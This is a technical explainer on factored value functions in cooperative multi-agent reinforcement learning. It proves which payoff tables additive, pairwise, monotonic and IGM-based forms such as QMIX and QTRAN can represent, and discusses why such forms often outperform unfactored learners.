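# What factored value functions cannot represent in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why they often outperform unfactored ones

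## Background: learning the value of joint actions

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents can learn, by trial and error, to act as a team. At each time step every agent picks an action, the actions take effect together, and the environment returns a single number, the reward, for the whole team. Possible applications include traffic signals, self-driving vehicles and factories with many interacting machines, though many experiments use games, particularly small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II where each agent controls one unit.

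Multi-agent reinforcement learning is hard because the value of one agent's action depends on what the other agents do at the same time. A *joint action* is one choice of action for every agent at a given time step. A team could learn a separate value for every joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Many methods therefore compute the value from components that each depend on the action of one agent or a few. Such a *factored value function* cannot represent every pattern of values, but learners that use one often outperform learners that use an unfactored one.

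### Q-learning, alone and in a team

Q-learning is a standard method for a single agent. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less. After each step the agent knows the state $s$, its action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and it moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

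$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target. The target includes the agent's estimate for the next state, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the states that lead to it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the target.

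Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2002), list three things Q-learning needs to converge to the right values: a suitably decaying learning rate, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and a representation that can give each pair a value independent of all the others. Factored value functions, by design, do not meet the third requirement.

To extend the action-value function to a team, we replace the action $a$ with the joint action $\mathbf a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and leave everything else unchanged. The result is the *joint action-value function*, or joint Q. A learner that estimates it directly, without imposing a split into parts, is an *unfactored* or *joint* learner. If every agent can see the full state, the team's problem is a single-agent problem with a very long list of actions.

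The length of that list is a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of agents. With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ joint actions. Six agents with three actions each have 729, ten have 59,049, and eight agents with six actions each have more than a million (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019, *Deep Coordination Graphs*). A joint learner must gather experience of all these combinations or rely on its network to generalise from some to others. It must also search them for the maximum whenever it computes a target or picks an action.

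### Agents that see only part of the state

In most problems of interest no agent sees the full state. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of states $S$, and a set of actions $A_i$ for each of $n$ agents;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf a)$, which depend on the joint action;
- one reward function $r(s,\mathbf a)$ for the whole team;
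- an observation function, which determines what each agent sees of the state;
- the discount factor $\gamma$.

Each agent $i$ must choose actions based only on its own history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions, which makes the problem far harder. Solving a fully observed problem optimally takes time polynomial in its size, whereas solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes as essentially doubly exponential. With full observation, each agent could compute the best joint action from the state and play its own part, but an agent in a Dec-POMDP can't do this because the joint Q takes every agent's history as input and no single agent has them all.

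Training often happens in a simulator, though, where such limits need not apply. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the algorithm may use the true state, all the histories and all the actions during training, but afterwards each agent must act using only its own history. The idea has no agreed formal definition. Amato takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available to the agents during learning but not during execution.

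So whatever the algorithm learns centrally, it must give each agent a function $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$, called a *utility*, that the agent can maximise alone. A utility is not strictly a value function, since it need not predict any return. Its values can be any numbers that give the right result when combined with the other agents' utilities.

### The IGM condition

"Comes out right" has a precise meaning, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the individual-global-max or *IGM condition*. The utilities $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ satisfy it for a joint Q at the joint history $\boldsymbol\tau = (\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)$ if

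$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a} Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\tau_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(\tau_n,a_n)\Big)$$

In words: if each agent picks its own favourite action, the picks together make up the best joint action. Take two agents with two actions and these payoffs, which come from a test game that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, devised:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
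|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

If both agents have a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, each picks B when choosing alone. The condition holds because (B, B) is the largest entry in the table. It would also hold with utilities of −5 and 300, because it depends only on where the maximum lies.

Any single table with one best entry passes this test for some choice of utilities. One such choice assigns 1 to each agent's action in the best joint action and 0 to all its other actions. The condition is harder to meet under partial observation, where an agent can have the same local history in several situations that call for different actions.

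### Three ways to build the joint Q

The *additive form* is a plain sum of utilities:

$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) = \sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$$

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced value-decomposition networks (VDN), which use this additive form. Each term depends on only one agent's action, so maximising each term separately maximises the sum, and the IGM condition holds.

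The *pairwise form* adds terms that depend on two agents' actions, for every pair in some chosen set $E$:

$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) = \sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(\tau_i,a_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} Q_{ij}(\tau_i,\tau_j,a_i,a_j)$$

Replacing the pairs with larger groups gives a higher-order form. The pairwise terms can express that two agents should act together, but they also make each agent's best action depend on its partners' actions. The agents must pass messages to find a good joint action, and message passing is guaranteed to converge only if the pairs form no loops. The pairwise form therefore suits teams that can communicate, or a central controller, better than agents that act independently.

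The *monotonic form* keeps one utility per agent but combines them in a more flexible way:

$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,s,\mathbf a) = f_s\big(Q_1(\tau_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(\tau_n,a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Because the joint Q never falls when a utility rises, it is highest when every agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility, so the IGM condition holds again. This form can also represent the payoff table above, which a sum of utilities cannot. In a sum, the two diagonal entries would have to add up to the same total as the other two, but 0 + 8 is not 1 + 1. The monotonic function $x + y + 6\min(x,y)$, applied to utilities of 0 and 1, reproduces the table exactly.

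QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, learns the function $f_s$ with a *mixing network*, a small neural network that takes the utilities as inputs and returns the joint Q. Its weights are all non-negative, which is enough to make it monotonic. Other networks, called hypernetworks, produce these weights by taking the true state as input and applying an absolute value to their output. If the state were instead an input to the mixing network, the joint Q could only increase with it, whereas the hypernetworks let the state raise or lower the joint Q. After training, the agents need only their utilities, not the mixing network or the state. Later designs such as QTRAN and QPLEX aim to represent a wider class of functions and try to require only the IGM condition.

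The savings are large. For a single state, these are the numbers that a plain table would have to hold:

| Team | Additive form | Pairwise form, all pairs | Unfactored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, 3 actions | 18 | 153 | 729 |
| 10 agents, 3 actions | 30 | 435 | 59,049 |
| 8 agents, 6 actions | 48 | 1,056 | 1,679,616 |

The monotonic form needs as many utilities as the additive form, plus the parameters of the mixing network.

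### Where the idea came from

Factored value functions are older than deep learning. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), Guestrin, Koller and Parr planned for teams in a known environment by approximating the joint value as a sum of local functions that each involve a few agents. They represented the dependencies as a *coordination graph*, with a node for each agent and an edge between agents who must coordinate directly. In their example, four agents share the value $Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$. Agent 4 works out its best reply to every combination of actions by agents 2 and 3, passes on a table of the results and is eliminated from the problem. Agent 3 then does the same, and so on until one agent remains and chooses its best action. The computation grows with how interconnected the graph is, not directly with the number of agents. In 2002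 Guestrin and colleagues applied the same kind of sum to Q-learning, where the environment is unknown, and Kok and Vlassis developed more scalable techniques on the same graphs in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (2006). These methods needed a graph specified in advance. In 2017 Sunehag and colleagues avoided this by removing all the edges. They gave each agent its own component, a deep recurrent network, and trained all the components through their sum using only the team reward. In 2018 QMIX replaced the sum with a monotonic mixture.

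### Three questions that papers often merge

People discussing factored methods tend to conflate three questions that have different answers: whether a function class can represent the true values, whether it can represent the best policy, and whether training will find that policy.

The payoff table above is part of a two-step game that Rashid and colleagues used to compare VDN and QMIX. At the first step, agent 1 alone chooses whether the pair will face this table or one in which every entry is 7. The best plan is to choose the table above and then play (B, B) for a payoff of 8. Both methods were trained with completely random exploration, so that neither could fail for lack of data. QMIX learned the entries almost exactly. VDN, which cannot represent the table, valued (B, B) at 6.51. That was still its highest value in the table, so it would have picked the right actions there. But because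 6.51 is less than 7, VDN chose the other table at the first step and received 7 instead of 8.

The additive form can still represent an optimal policy for this game, and for any other. Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and utilities can encode any deterministic policy by scoring the prescribed action 1 and all others 0. The sum of these utilities predicts reward badly, but the optimal joint action maximizes it. Böhmer and colleagues make this point about utilities in general, and Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues make it about the monotonic form in *Weighted QMIX* (2020). So when a factored learner ends up with a bad policy, its function class still contains a good one that it failed to find.

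Most of the difficulty is in training. The loss measures how accurate the values are, not whether the best action ranks first. The Weighted QMIX paper proves that when every joint action is weighted equally, the monotonic function closest to the true values can have its maximum at the wrong joint action. Exploration can also mislead agents. Böhmer and colleagues describe two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Attacking together succeeds, but attacking alone leads to injury, so attacking looks bad on average as long as the partner acts at random. Each hunter may therefore learn not to attack, even though attacking together would be best. This failure is called *relative overgeneralisation*.

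Learning therefore depends heavily on which joint actions the training data contain, and theorists are still working out how much. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) analyse a mixing network without the monotonicity constraint. With uniformly random data, the network can fit every payoff perfectly while its utilities still select the wrong action. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that such solutions are unstable when the data are mostly greedy, so learning moves away from them. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts to establish when the greedy action under a factored value function converges to the global optimum.

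### The puzzle

An unfactored learner with a large enough network can represent the true joint Q-function, and therefore the best policy. One would expect it to outperform factored learners at least on small problems, where the number of joint actions is manageable.

Learning a separate value for every joint action often fails, even on small problems. Sunehag and colleagues used teams of just two agents and found that the centralised approach consistently failed on relatively simple tasks. Sometimes one agent learned something useful and the other stayed idle, because its exploration would have disturbed its partner and lowered the team's reward. VDN did much better. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied even simpler games with a single move, no state and no future. In one game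 with six agents and three actions each, a network with a separate output for each of the 729 joint actions failed to learn the payoffs from 100,000 random samples. Several factored learners got much closer from the same number.

Factored learners may outperform unfactored ones because factoring reduces estimation error by more than it increases representation error. *Representation error* is what remains in the best possible fit within a function class, however much data there is, and the unfactored learner has none. *Estimation error* comes from limited and noisy data, and it may be far worse with 729 numbers to learn than with 18. But it may also be that the usual test tasks seldom require functions that factored learners cannot represent, or that the advantage comes from something that often accompanies factoring, such as networks shared by all the agents. The evidence is also mixed.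 Hu and colleagues report that their unconstrained mixing network, which still starts from one utility per agent, consistently outperforms monotonic baselines. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a new family of factored methods but leaves open whether factoring is the best approach to decentralised control.

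## Proofs about additive, pairwise and monotonic forms

The proofs below establish exactly which value functions each of the three forms can represent. They take one state at a time and assume that every agent sees it, so the joint Q is a table with one entry per joint action. The last part of the section covers partial observation, which complicates the analysis.

### The additive form needs constant gains

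Suppose agent 1 is choosing between actions $a$ and $a'$, and agent 2 between $b$ and $b'$. If the joint Q is a sum $Q_1(a) + Q_2(b)$, then agent 1 gains $Q_1(a) - Q_1(a')$ by switching from $a'$ to $a$, whatever agent 2 does. Writing this gain out for $b$ and for $b'$ and rearranging gives a test:

$$Q(a,b) + Q(a',b') = Q(a,b') + Q(a',b)$$

Every additive table passes this test for every choice of the four actions. Conversely, every table that passes the test is additive, because for any reference actions $a_0$ and $b_0$, the utilities $Q_1(a) = Q(a,b_0)$ and $Q_2(b) = Q(a_0,b) - Q(a_0,b_0)$ add up to $Q(a,b)$ everywhere. With more than two agents, the table must pass the same test for every pair of agents while the others keep their actions fixed.

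The AND payoff is 1 if both agents act and 0 otherwise. The entries for "both act" and "neither acts" add up to 1, and the other two add up to 0. These sums would be equal if the payoff were additive, so an additive function cannot express one of the simplest kinds of teamwork, in which acting is worth something only if the partner acts too.

We can also measure how small the additive class is. For six agents with three actions each, the additive form stores 18 numbers, but some of them are redundant: adding 5 to all of one agent's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves the sum unchanged. To remove the redundancy, give each agent a reference action with utility 0 and keep one shared constant. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, that leaves $1 + n(k-1)$ free numbers. In the pairwise form each pair contributes another $(k-1)^2$, for a total of

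$$1 + n(k-1) + \binom{n}{2}(k-1)^2$$

The pattern continues for larger groups. Each group of $j$ agents adds $(k-1)^j$ free numbers, and by the binomial theorem the total reaches $k^n$ when the group is the whole team. For six agents with three actions:

| Largest group allowed | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 agent (additive) | 13 |
| 2 agents (pairwise) | 73 |
| 3 agents | 233 |
| 4 agents | 473 |
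| 5 agents | 665 |
| 6 agents (unfactored) | 729 |

So the pairwise form, with every pair included, covers a 73-dimensional subspace of a 729-dimensional space. A table filled with random real numbers would have zero probability of falling in that subspace.

### The monotonic form needs gains that keep their sign

In an additive function, an agent's gain from switching actions is the same whatever its partners do. In the monotonic form, the size of the gain can vary, but the agent's ranking of its own actions cannot reverse when its partners' actions change. For any two of the agent's actions, one must be at least as good as the other against every combination of the partners' actions.

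This is necessary because one of the two actions, say $a$, must have a utility at least as high as the other's, and the joint Q never falls when a utility rises. The joint Q is therefore at least as high with $a$ as with $a'$, whatever the partners do.

The condition is also sufficient. If it holds, we can sort each agent's actions from worst to best and use each action's position in the list as its utility. The values in the table then never decrease when an agent moves up its list, so interpolating between them gives a monotonic function that matches every entry.

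AND meets the condition because acting is never worse than staying idle. With utilities of 1 for acting and 0 for idling, the monotonic function $\min(x,y)$ reproduces the table. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020) states the ordering condition with strict inequalities, which AND would fail because acting gains nothing when the partner is idle. But a monotonic function can be flat in places, so these ties don't prevent it from representing the table. The paper also notes that QMIX's mixing network, given enough width, can approximate any monotonic function as closely as desired.

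The matching payoff is 1 if both agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. It fails the condition because each agent's best action depends on which action its partner chooses.

A single entry can decide the matter. Take the payoff table from the two-step game and replace its top-left entry with a variable $t$:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | $t$ | 1 |
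| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The table is additive only if $t = -6$, when the two diagonals have equal sums. It is monotonic for every $t$ up to 1, since B is never the worse choice. Above 1, A becomes the better reply to A and the ranking reverses. Rashid and colleagues use $t = 0$ as their monotonic example and $t = 2$ as their nonmonotonic one.

They also offer a rule of thumb, which first appeared in the original QMIX paper: the monotonic form cannot represent a function if an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step. That is true, but the form excludes other functions as well. Consider this table:

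| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 6 | 7 |

Agent 1 should always play C and agent 2 should always play Y, so neither needs to know anything about the other. But agent 1's ranking of A and B, neither of which it should ever play, depends on agent 2's action. That alone prevents a monotonic form from representing the table. The table still satisfies the IGM condition, which is why *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls methods such as QMIX incomplete.

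Monotonic tables don't form a linear space, so we can't measure how restrictive the monotonic form is by counting free numbers. For example, AND is monotonic, and so is the payoff that is 1 only if neither agent acts, but their sum is the matching payoff, which isn't monotonic. We can count orderings instead. With two agents, two actions each and no ties, the four entries can come in 24 orders. In a monotonic table, each agent has one action that is better whatever the other does, and these two actions can be chosen in 4 ways. Each choice fixes the highest and lowest entries but leaves the middle two in either order, so 8 of the 24 orders, or one in three, are monotonic. The share drops to one in 105 with three agents and about one in 778,000 with four. Real tasks don't produce random tables, so these shares don't predict how often a learner will encounter a nonmonotonic one.

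### Neither the pairwise nor the monotonic form contains the other

Every additive function is both pairwise and monotonic. With two agents, the pairwise form can represent any table, because its one pair term is the whole table. With three or more agents, it cannot represent some monotonic functions.

No pairwise function can represent the three-agent AND, which is 1 if all three agents act and 0 otherwise. The proof sums the eight entries of a function's table, with a plus sign where an even number of agents act and a minus sign where an odd number do. If a term depends only on agents 1 and 2, agent 3's choice changes the term's sign but not its value, so its contributions cancel. The same is true of terms for every other pair, single-agent utilities and constants. The signed sum of any pairwise function is therefore zero, but for the three-agent AND it is −1.

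*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to parity, where the payoff is 1 if an even number of agents act and 0 otherwise. The paper gives the signed sum as −2. It should be 4, since all four nonzero entries get a plus sign, but the proof only needs a nonzero sum. Parity is not monotonic either, because each agent's better action flips whenever a partner changes its action.

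| Payoff | Additive | Pairwise | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents that act | yes | yes | yes |
| AND, two agents | no | yes | yes |
| Matching, two agents | no | yes | no |
| AND, three agents | no | no | yes |
| Parity, three agents | no | no | no |

Pairwise and monotonic forms can each represent functions that the other cannot. A learner that moves from a monotonic mixture to pairwise terms, as *PairVDN* (2025) proposes, becomes able to represent functions like the matching payoff but can no longer represent functions like the three-agent AND.

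### When only the number of agents matters

In many coordination problems it makes no difference who acts, only how many do. Suppose each of $n$ agents either acts or stays idle, and the reward is $g(m)$, where $m$ is the number that act. For these games there is a clean answer to how large the groups must be:

*A sum of terms over groups of at most $f$ agents can represent $g$ if and only if $g$ is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $f$.*

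Here "is a polynomial" means that some polynomial takes the right values at $m = 0, 1, \dots, n$.

For one direction, let $x_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ acts and 0 if not, and let $m$ be the number of agents that act. The product of the $x_i$ over a group is 1 only if the whole group acts. The sum of these products over all groups of size $j$ is therefore $\binom{m}{j}$, which is a polynomial of degree $j$ in $m$. Every polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $f$ is a weighted sum of $\binom{m}{0}, \dots, \binom{m}{f}$, so sums of terms over groups of up to $f$ agents can represent all of them.

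For the other direction, suppose $g(m)$ equals a sum of terms that each depend on at most $f$ agents. Each term is a function of zeros and ones, so we can write it as a weighted sum of products of the $x_i$. We then average both sides over every relabelling of the agents. This leaves $g(m)$ unchanged, since it depends only on the number of acting agents. The average of a product over $j$ agents is the share of all $j$-agent groups in which everyone acts, $\binom{m}{j} / \binom{n}{j}$. This is a polynomial in $m$ of degree $j$, and $j$ is at most $f$, so $g$ has degree at most $f$.

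Repeated differencing gives the degree of $g$. The first round takes the differences between neighbouring values of $g$, and each later round does the same to the previous round's results. The function has degree at most $f$ if every round after the $f$-th contains only zeros.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, devised a four-agent game of this type with rewards of 0, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 8, depending on how many agents choose action B. They showed that the five equations a pairwise form would have to satisfy contradict one another, so it cannot represent the game. The polynomial result also rules out the pairwise form, because the third differences of the rewards, −0.3 and 7.5, are not zero. It rules out a form built from triples as well, because the fourth difference is 7.8.

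The monotonic form can represent one of these games exactly when $g$ only rises or only falls as more agents act. When one agent switches from idle to acting while $m$ partners are acting, the reward moves from $g(m)$ to $g(m+1)$, so the agent's ranking of the two actions reverses only if $g$ rises in some places and falls in others. The monotonic form can't represent the game of Kang and colleagues because the reward dips slightly, from 0 to −0.1. If the −0.1 were 0, the monotonic form could represent the game, while the additive, pairwise and three-agent forms still could not.

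### The Platonia dilemma

The most extreme case comes from a puzzle that Castellini and colleagues adapted. A trillionaire promises 20 people that anyone who sends a telegram by noon the next day will get a billion dollars, provided that nobody else sends one. In the cooperative version, called the *Platonia dilemma*, the whole team is rewarded if exactly one agent sends a telegram and gets nothing otherwise. With six agents the reward is 6, so $g$ takes the values 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

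A polynomial with these values is zero at $m = 0, 2, 3, 4, 5$ and 6. That is six roots, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has at most as many roots as its degree. So the degree is at least 6, and this polynomial does the job:

$$g(m) = -\tfrac{1}{20}\,m(m-2)(m-3)(m-4)(m-5)(m-6)$$

No form with groups smaller than the whole team can represent the game. The same argument works for any number of agents, because with $n$ agents the polynomial has $n$ roots, so only the whole team is a large enough group. The monotonic form also fails, because the reward rises and then falls.

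Larger groups don't always fit the target better, either. If each agent's action is coded as +1 for idle and −1 for send, and all 64 joint actions count equally, products of these codes over different groups are uncorrelated. The best fit therefore keeps the products for the allowed groups and drops the rest. A product over $j$ agents has the coefficient $6(6-2j)/64$, which is zero for $j = 3$, so adding every triple to the pairwise form does not improve the fit. Both forms leave a mean squared error of 27/16, or about 1.69, which the trained networks of Castellini and colleagues also reached with pairs and with triples.

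Part of the difficulty is that the pairwise form only adds its terms up. Kang and colleagues instead pass the terms through a nonlinear mixing network, and for the Platonia dilemma a single unit of such a network is enough:

$$g(m) = 12\,\max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac12 - (m-1)^2\big)$$

The square is a pairwise function, because expanding $m^2$ produces only terms like $x_i$ and $x_i x_j$. Taking the maximum with zero then sets every case except $m = 1$ to zero. This extra step makes the best joint action harder to find. Kang and colleagues use networks made of linear pieces, run message passing once for each piece and keep the best result. With $h$ hidden units there can be $2^h$ pieces, so they also developed a faster search that guarantees only a local optimum. Using larger groups in an ordinary sum is also computationally demanding. Gupta and colleagues point out that the number of groups of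 size $f$ grows roughly as $n^f$, each group needs a table with $k^f$ entries, and finding the best joint action is already NP-hard for pairs when the graph contains loops.

### The forms exclude values, not policies

Despite these limits, a factored learner can still play the Platonia dilemma perfectly. Suppose agent 1 has a utility of 1 for sending a telegram and 0 for idling, and every other agent has the opposite utilities. If each agent picks the action with the higher utility, exactly one telegram is sent and the team collects its reward.

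The same scoring works for any deterministic policy when all agents see the state. The resulting sum is additive and monotonic, so neither form rules out an optimal policy. The Weighted QMIX paper by Rashid and colleagues makes this point about the monotonic form.

Sometimes a form can rank all the joint actions correctly even though it can't represent the reward function. In the dispersion game of Castellini and colleagues, six agents should split as evenly as possible between two actions. The rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 as the number $m$ of agents choosing the first action goes from 0 to 6. This function also has degree 6, so the pairwise form can't represent it. But the pairwise form can represent $m(6-m)$, which takes the values 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0 and puts all 64 joint actions in the correct order.

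Agents who choose independently can reliably satisfy a rule such as "exactly two of five drones must climb" if drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do. Gupta and colleagues argue that they can't, and calculate that the best such agents can do is succeed 34.56% of the time, but this assumes that every drone climbs with the same probability. In another of their proofs, the target policy picks one of $n$ agents at random to act. Independent agents can't reproduce that random choice, but they can earn the same reward by always having agent 1 act.

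Treating the agents identically does limit them in the Platonia dilemma. If six agents share one network and receive the same input, the best they can do is each send a telegram with probability 1/6. Exactly one telegram then goes out with probability $(5/6)^5$, or about 40%. When QMIX's agents share weights, it avoids this problem by including each agent's ID in that agent's input.

Partial observation restricts both values and policies. An agent's utility depends on its own history, so the agent must rank its actions the same way in every state it can't tell apart. If action A is better in one of these states and action B is better in another, QMIX cannot represent the true values, even if the table for each state is monotonic. The mixing network's weights depend on the state, but they can't be negative, so the network can't reverse a ranking.

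*ConcaveQ* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argues against monotonic methods by giving an upper bound on the share of states in which a monotonic function picks the optimal joint action. The bound holds for large enough teams and shrinks as the number of agents or actions grows. It assumes that each agent sees only a local part of the state and that the optimal joint actions are spread uniformly over the possibilities. However, the paper compares these agents with a controller that sees everything. The argument relies on each agent choosing from its local information alone, which is equally true of any other method with decentralised execution, including ConcaveQ.

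Suppose two agents each see only their own coin toss, and the team wins if each correctly names the other's coin. A controller that sees both coins can always win. The agents can win at most half the time, whatever value function they use, because any guess agent 1 makes is right only half the time. They reach that limit if each names its own coin, since both are then right whenever the coins match.

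## Forms that require only consistent individual choices

QTRAN, QPLEX and the newer QFIX aim to enforce only the IGM condition, so they represent many more functions than additive and monotonic forms, which constrain every entry of the value table.

### What the IGM condition excludes

An agent can have several equally good actions, so we need a version of the condition that allows ties. Let $B_i(\tau_i)$ be the set of actions that maximise agent $i$'s utility given its own history. The condition is then an equality between sets:

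$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a} Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) = B_1(\tau_1)\times\dots\times B_n(\tau_n)$$

A joint Q belongs to the IGM class exactly when each agent $i$ has a set of actions $B_i$ such that the best joint actions are exactly the combinations of one action from each set. These sets are sufficient because a utility of 1 for the actions in $B_i$ and 0 for the rest makes the actions in $B_i$ individually best for agent $i$. All other joint actions can have any values below the maximum.

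With full observation and a single best joint action, the consistency condition doesn't rule out any payoff table. It therefore allows all 24 orderings of a two-by-two table without ties, while the monotonic form allows 8. Son and colleagues tested QTRAN, VDN and QMIX on 310 random three-by-three tables with entries between 0 and 1. QTRAN found the best joint action in every table, while VDN and QMIX missed it in more than half of the nonmonotonic ones.

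Ties between best joint actions can violate the condition. In the matching payoff, the best joint actions are (A, A) and (B, B). Any product of the two agents' action sets that contains both also contains (A, B) and (B, A), which are worth 0. The Platonia dilemma violates the condition for the same reason. With six agents, it has six best joint actions, one for each possible sender, and any product that contains all six contains all 64 joint actions.

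Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for the XOR game, which pays 1 if two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. This game has the matching payoff with one agent's actions relabelled. The researchers fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the four payoffs with equal weights, using six random seeds, and none reached zero error.

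This limit is mild, because adding a tiny bonus to one of the tied joint actions breaks the tie and puts the table in the IGM class. With full observation, the class therefore contains functions arbitrarily close to any table. On the XOR game, the best additive fit has a mean squared error of 1/4 and the best monotonic fit has 1/6, but a method that covers the whole IGM class can bring the error as close to zero as we like.

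A second experiment by Fu and colleagues is consistent with this. When the agents collected their own data, mostly by acting greedily, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all learned a value near 1 for one of the two best joint actions, which is enough to get the highest reward. The overall error of VDN and QMIX grew during training because their values for the other joint actions were wrong. QPLEX's error kept shrinking but never reached zero.

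The same paper extends the XOR game over multiple time steps in a grid world called *Bridge*. Two agents must swap sides across a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to wait. The best possible score is −0.48. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, reached it when each agent had its own policy or received its ID as an input. QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48 over three runs. Fu and colleagues attribute these scores to limits on what the methods can represent, but ties alone can't explain QPLEX's score, since QPLEX can represent functions that almost match the tied values and select an optimal plan. Sharing networks between agents may be part of the problem. The observations look the same from both ends of the bridge, and a policy-gradient learner with one shared policy and no IDs also scored below the optimum, at −0.64.

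Under partial observation, the condition can be impossible to satisfy, even with a tiny bonus. Suppose agent 1 sees a coin toss, agent 2 doesn't, and the team earns 1 if both name the coin correctly. The best joint action is (heads, heads) after heads and (tails, tails) after tails, so there are no ties for a bonus to break. But agent 2 has the same history in both cases, so $B_2$ must be the same set in both, and no utilities can satisfy the condition.

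The true values are not close to the IGM class. Suppose agent 2's utility favours heads. Then after tails, some joint action in which agent 2 says "heads" must be worth more than (tails, tails), although their true values are 0 and 1 respectively. The best compromise puts both near 1/2, for a mean squared error of 1/16 over the eight entries. But the team loses no reward from this. Agent 2 has to guess, so no decentralised team can win more than half the time, and the IGM class contains functions that achieve this by having agent 1 name the coin and agent 2 always say "heads".

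### QTRAN ties the utilities to an unrestricted joint Q

QTRAN learns the joint Q with a separate network that need not satisfy the IGM condition, and uses penalties to bring the utilities into line with it. It trains three components: the utilities $Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$, the joint Q, and an offset $V(\boldsymbol\tau)$ that doesn't depend on the actions. Let $\bar{\mathbf a}$ be the joint action in which every agent maximises its own utility. The penalties push the components towards

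$$\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,a_i) + V(\boldsymbol\tau)\ \begin{cases} = Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) & \text{if } \mathbf a = \bar{\mathbf a}\\ \ge Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The shifted sum touches the joint Q at $\bar{\mathbf a}$ and never falls below it elsewhere. Since $\bar{\mathbf a}$ maximises the sum, it must also maximise the joint Q:

$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\bar{\mathbf a}) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,\bar a_i) + V(\boldsymbol\tau) \ \ge\ \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,a_i) + V(\boldsymbol\tau)\ \ge\ Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a)$$

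The offset matters under partial observation because each utility depends on only one agent's history, while the best achievable value can depend on the agents' histories in combination. With full observation, the offset can be zero.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three squared errors:

- the difference between the joint Q and its Q-learning target, which uses the agents' own greedy actions at the next step and so avoids searching all joint actions;
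- the gap between the shifted sum and the joint Q at $\bar{\mathbf a}$;
- at the joint action in the data, the amount (if any) by which the shifted sum falls below the joint Q.

For the last two errors the algorithm holds the joint Q fixed, so only the utilities and the offset adjust.

Son and colleagues illustrate the method with this payoff table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
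| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

After 20,000 steps of random exploration, QTRAN's joint Q was within 0.02 of every entry in the payoff table. One agent's utilities for A, B and C were 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25, and the other's were 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. Both agents therefore choose A, and their utilities add up to the correct value of 8.00. If the second agent switches to B, the sum drops only to 6.13, while the true payoff drops to −12. The inequality allows this because it only prevents the sum from being too low.

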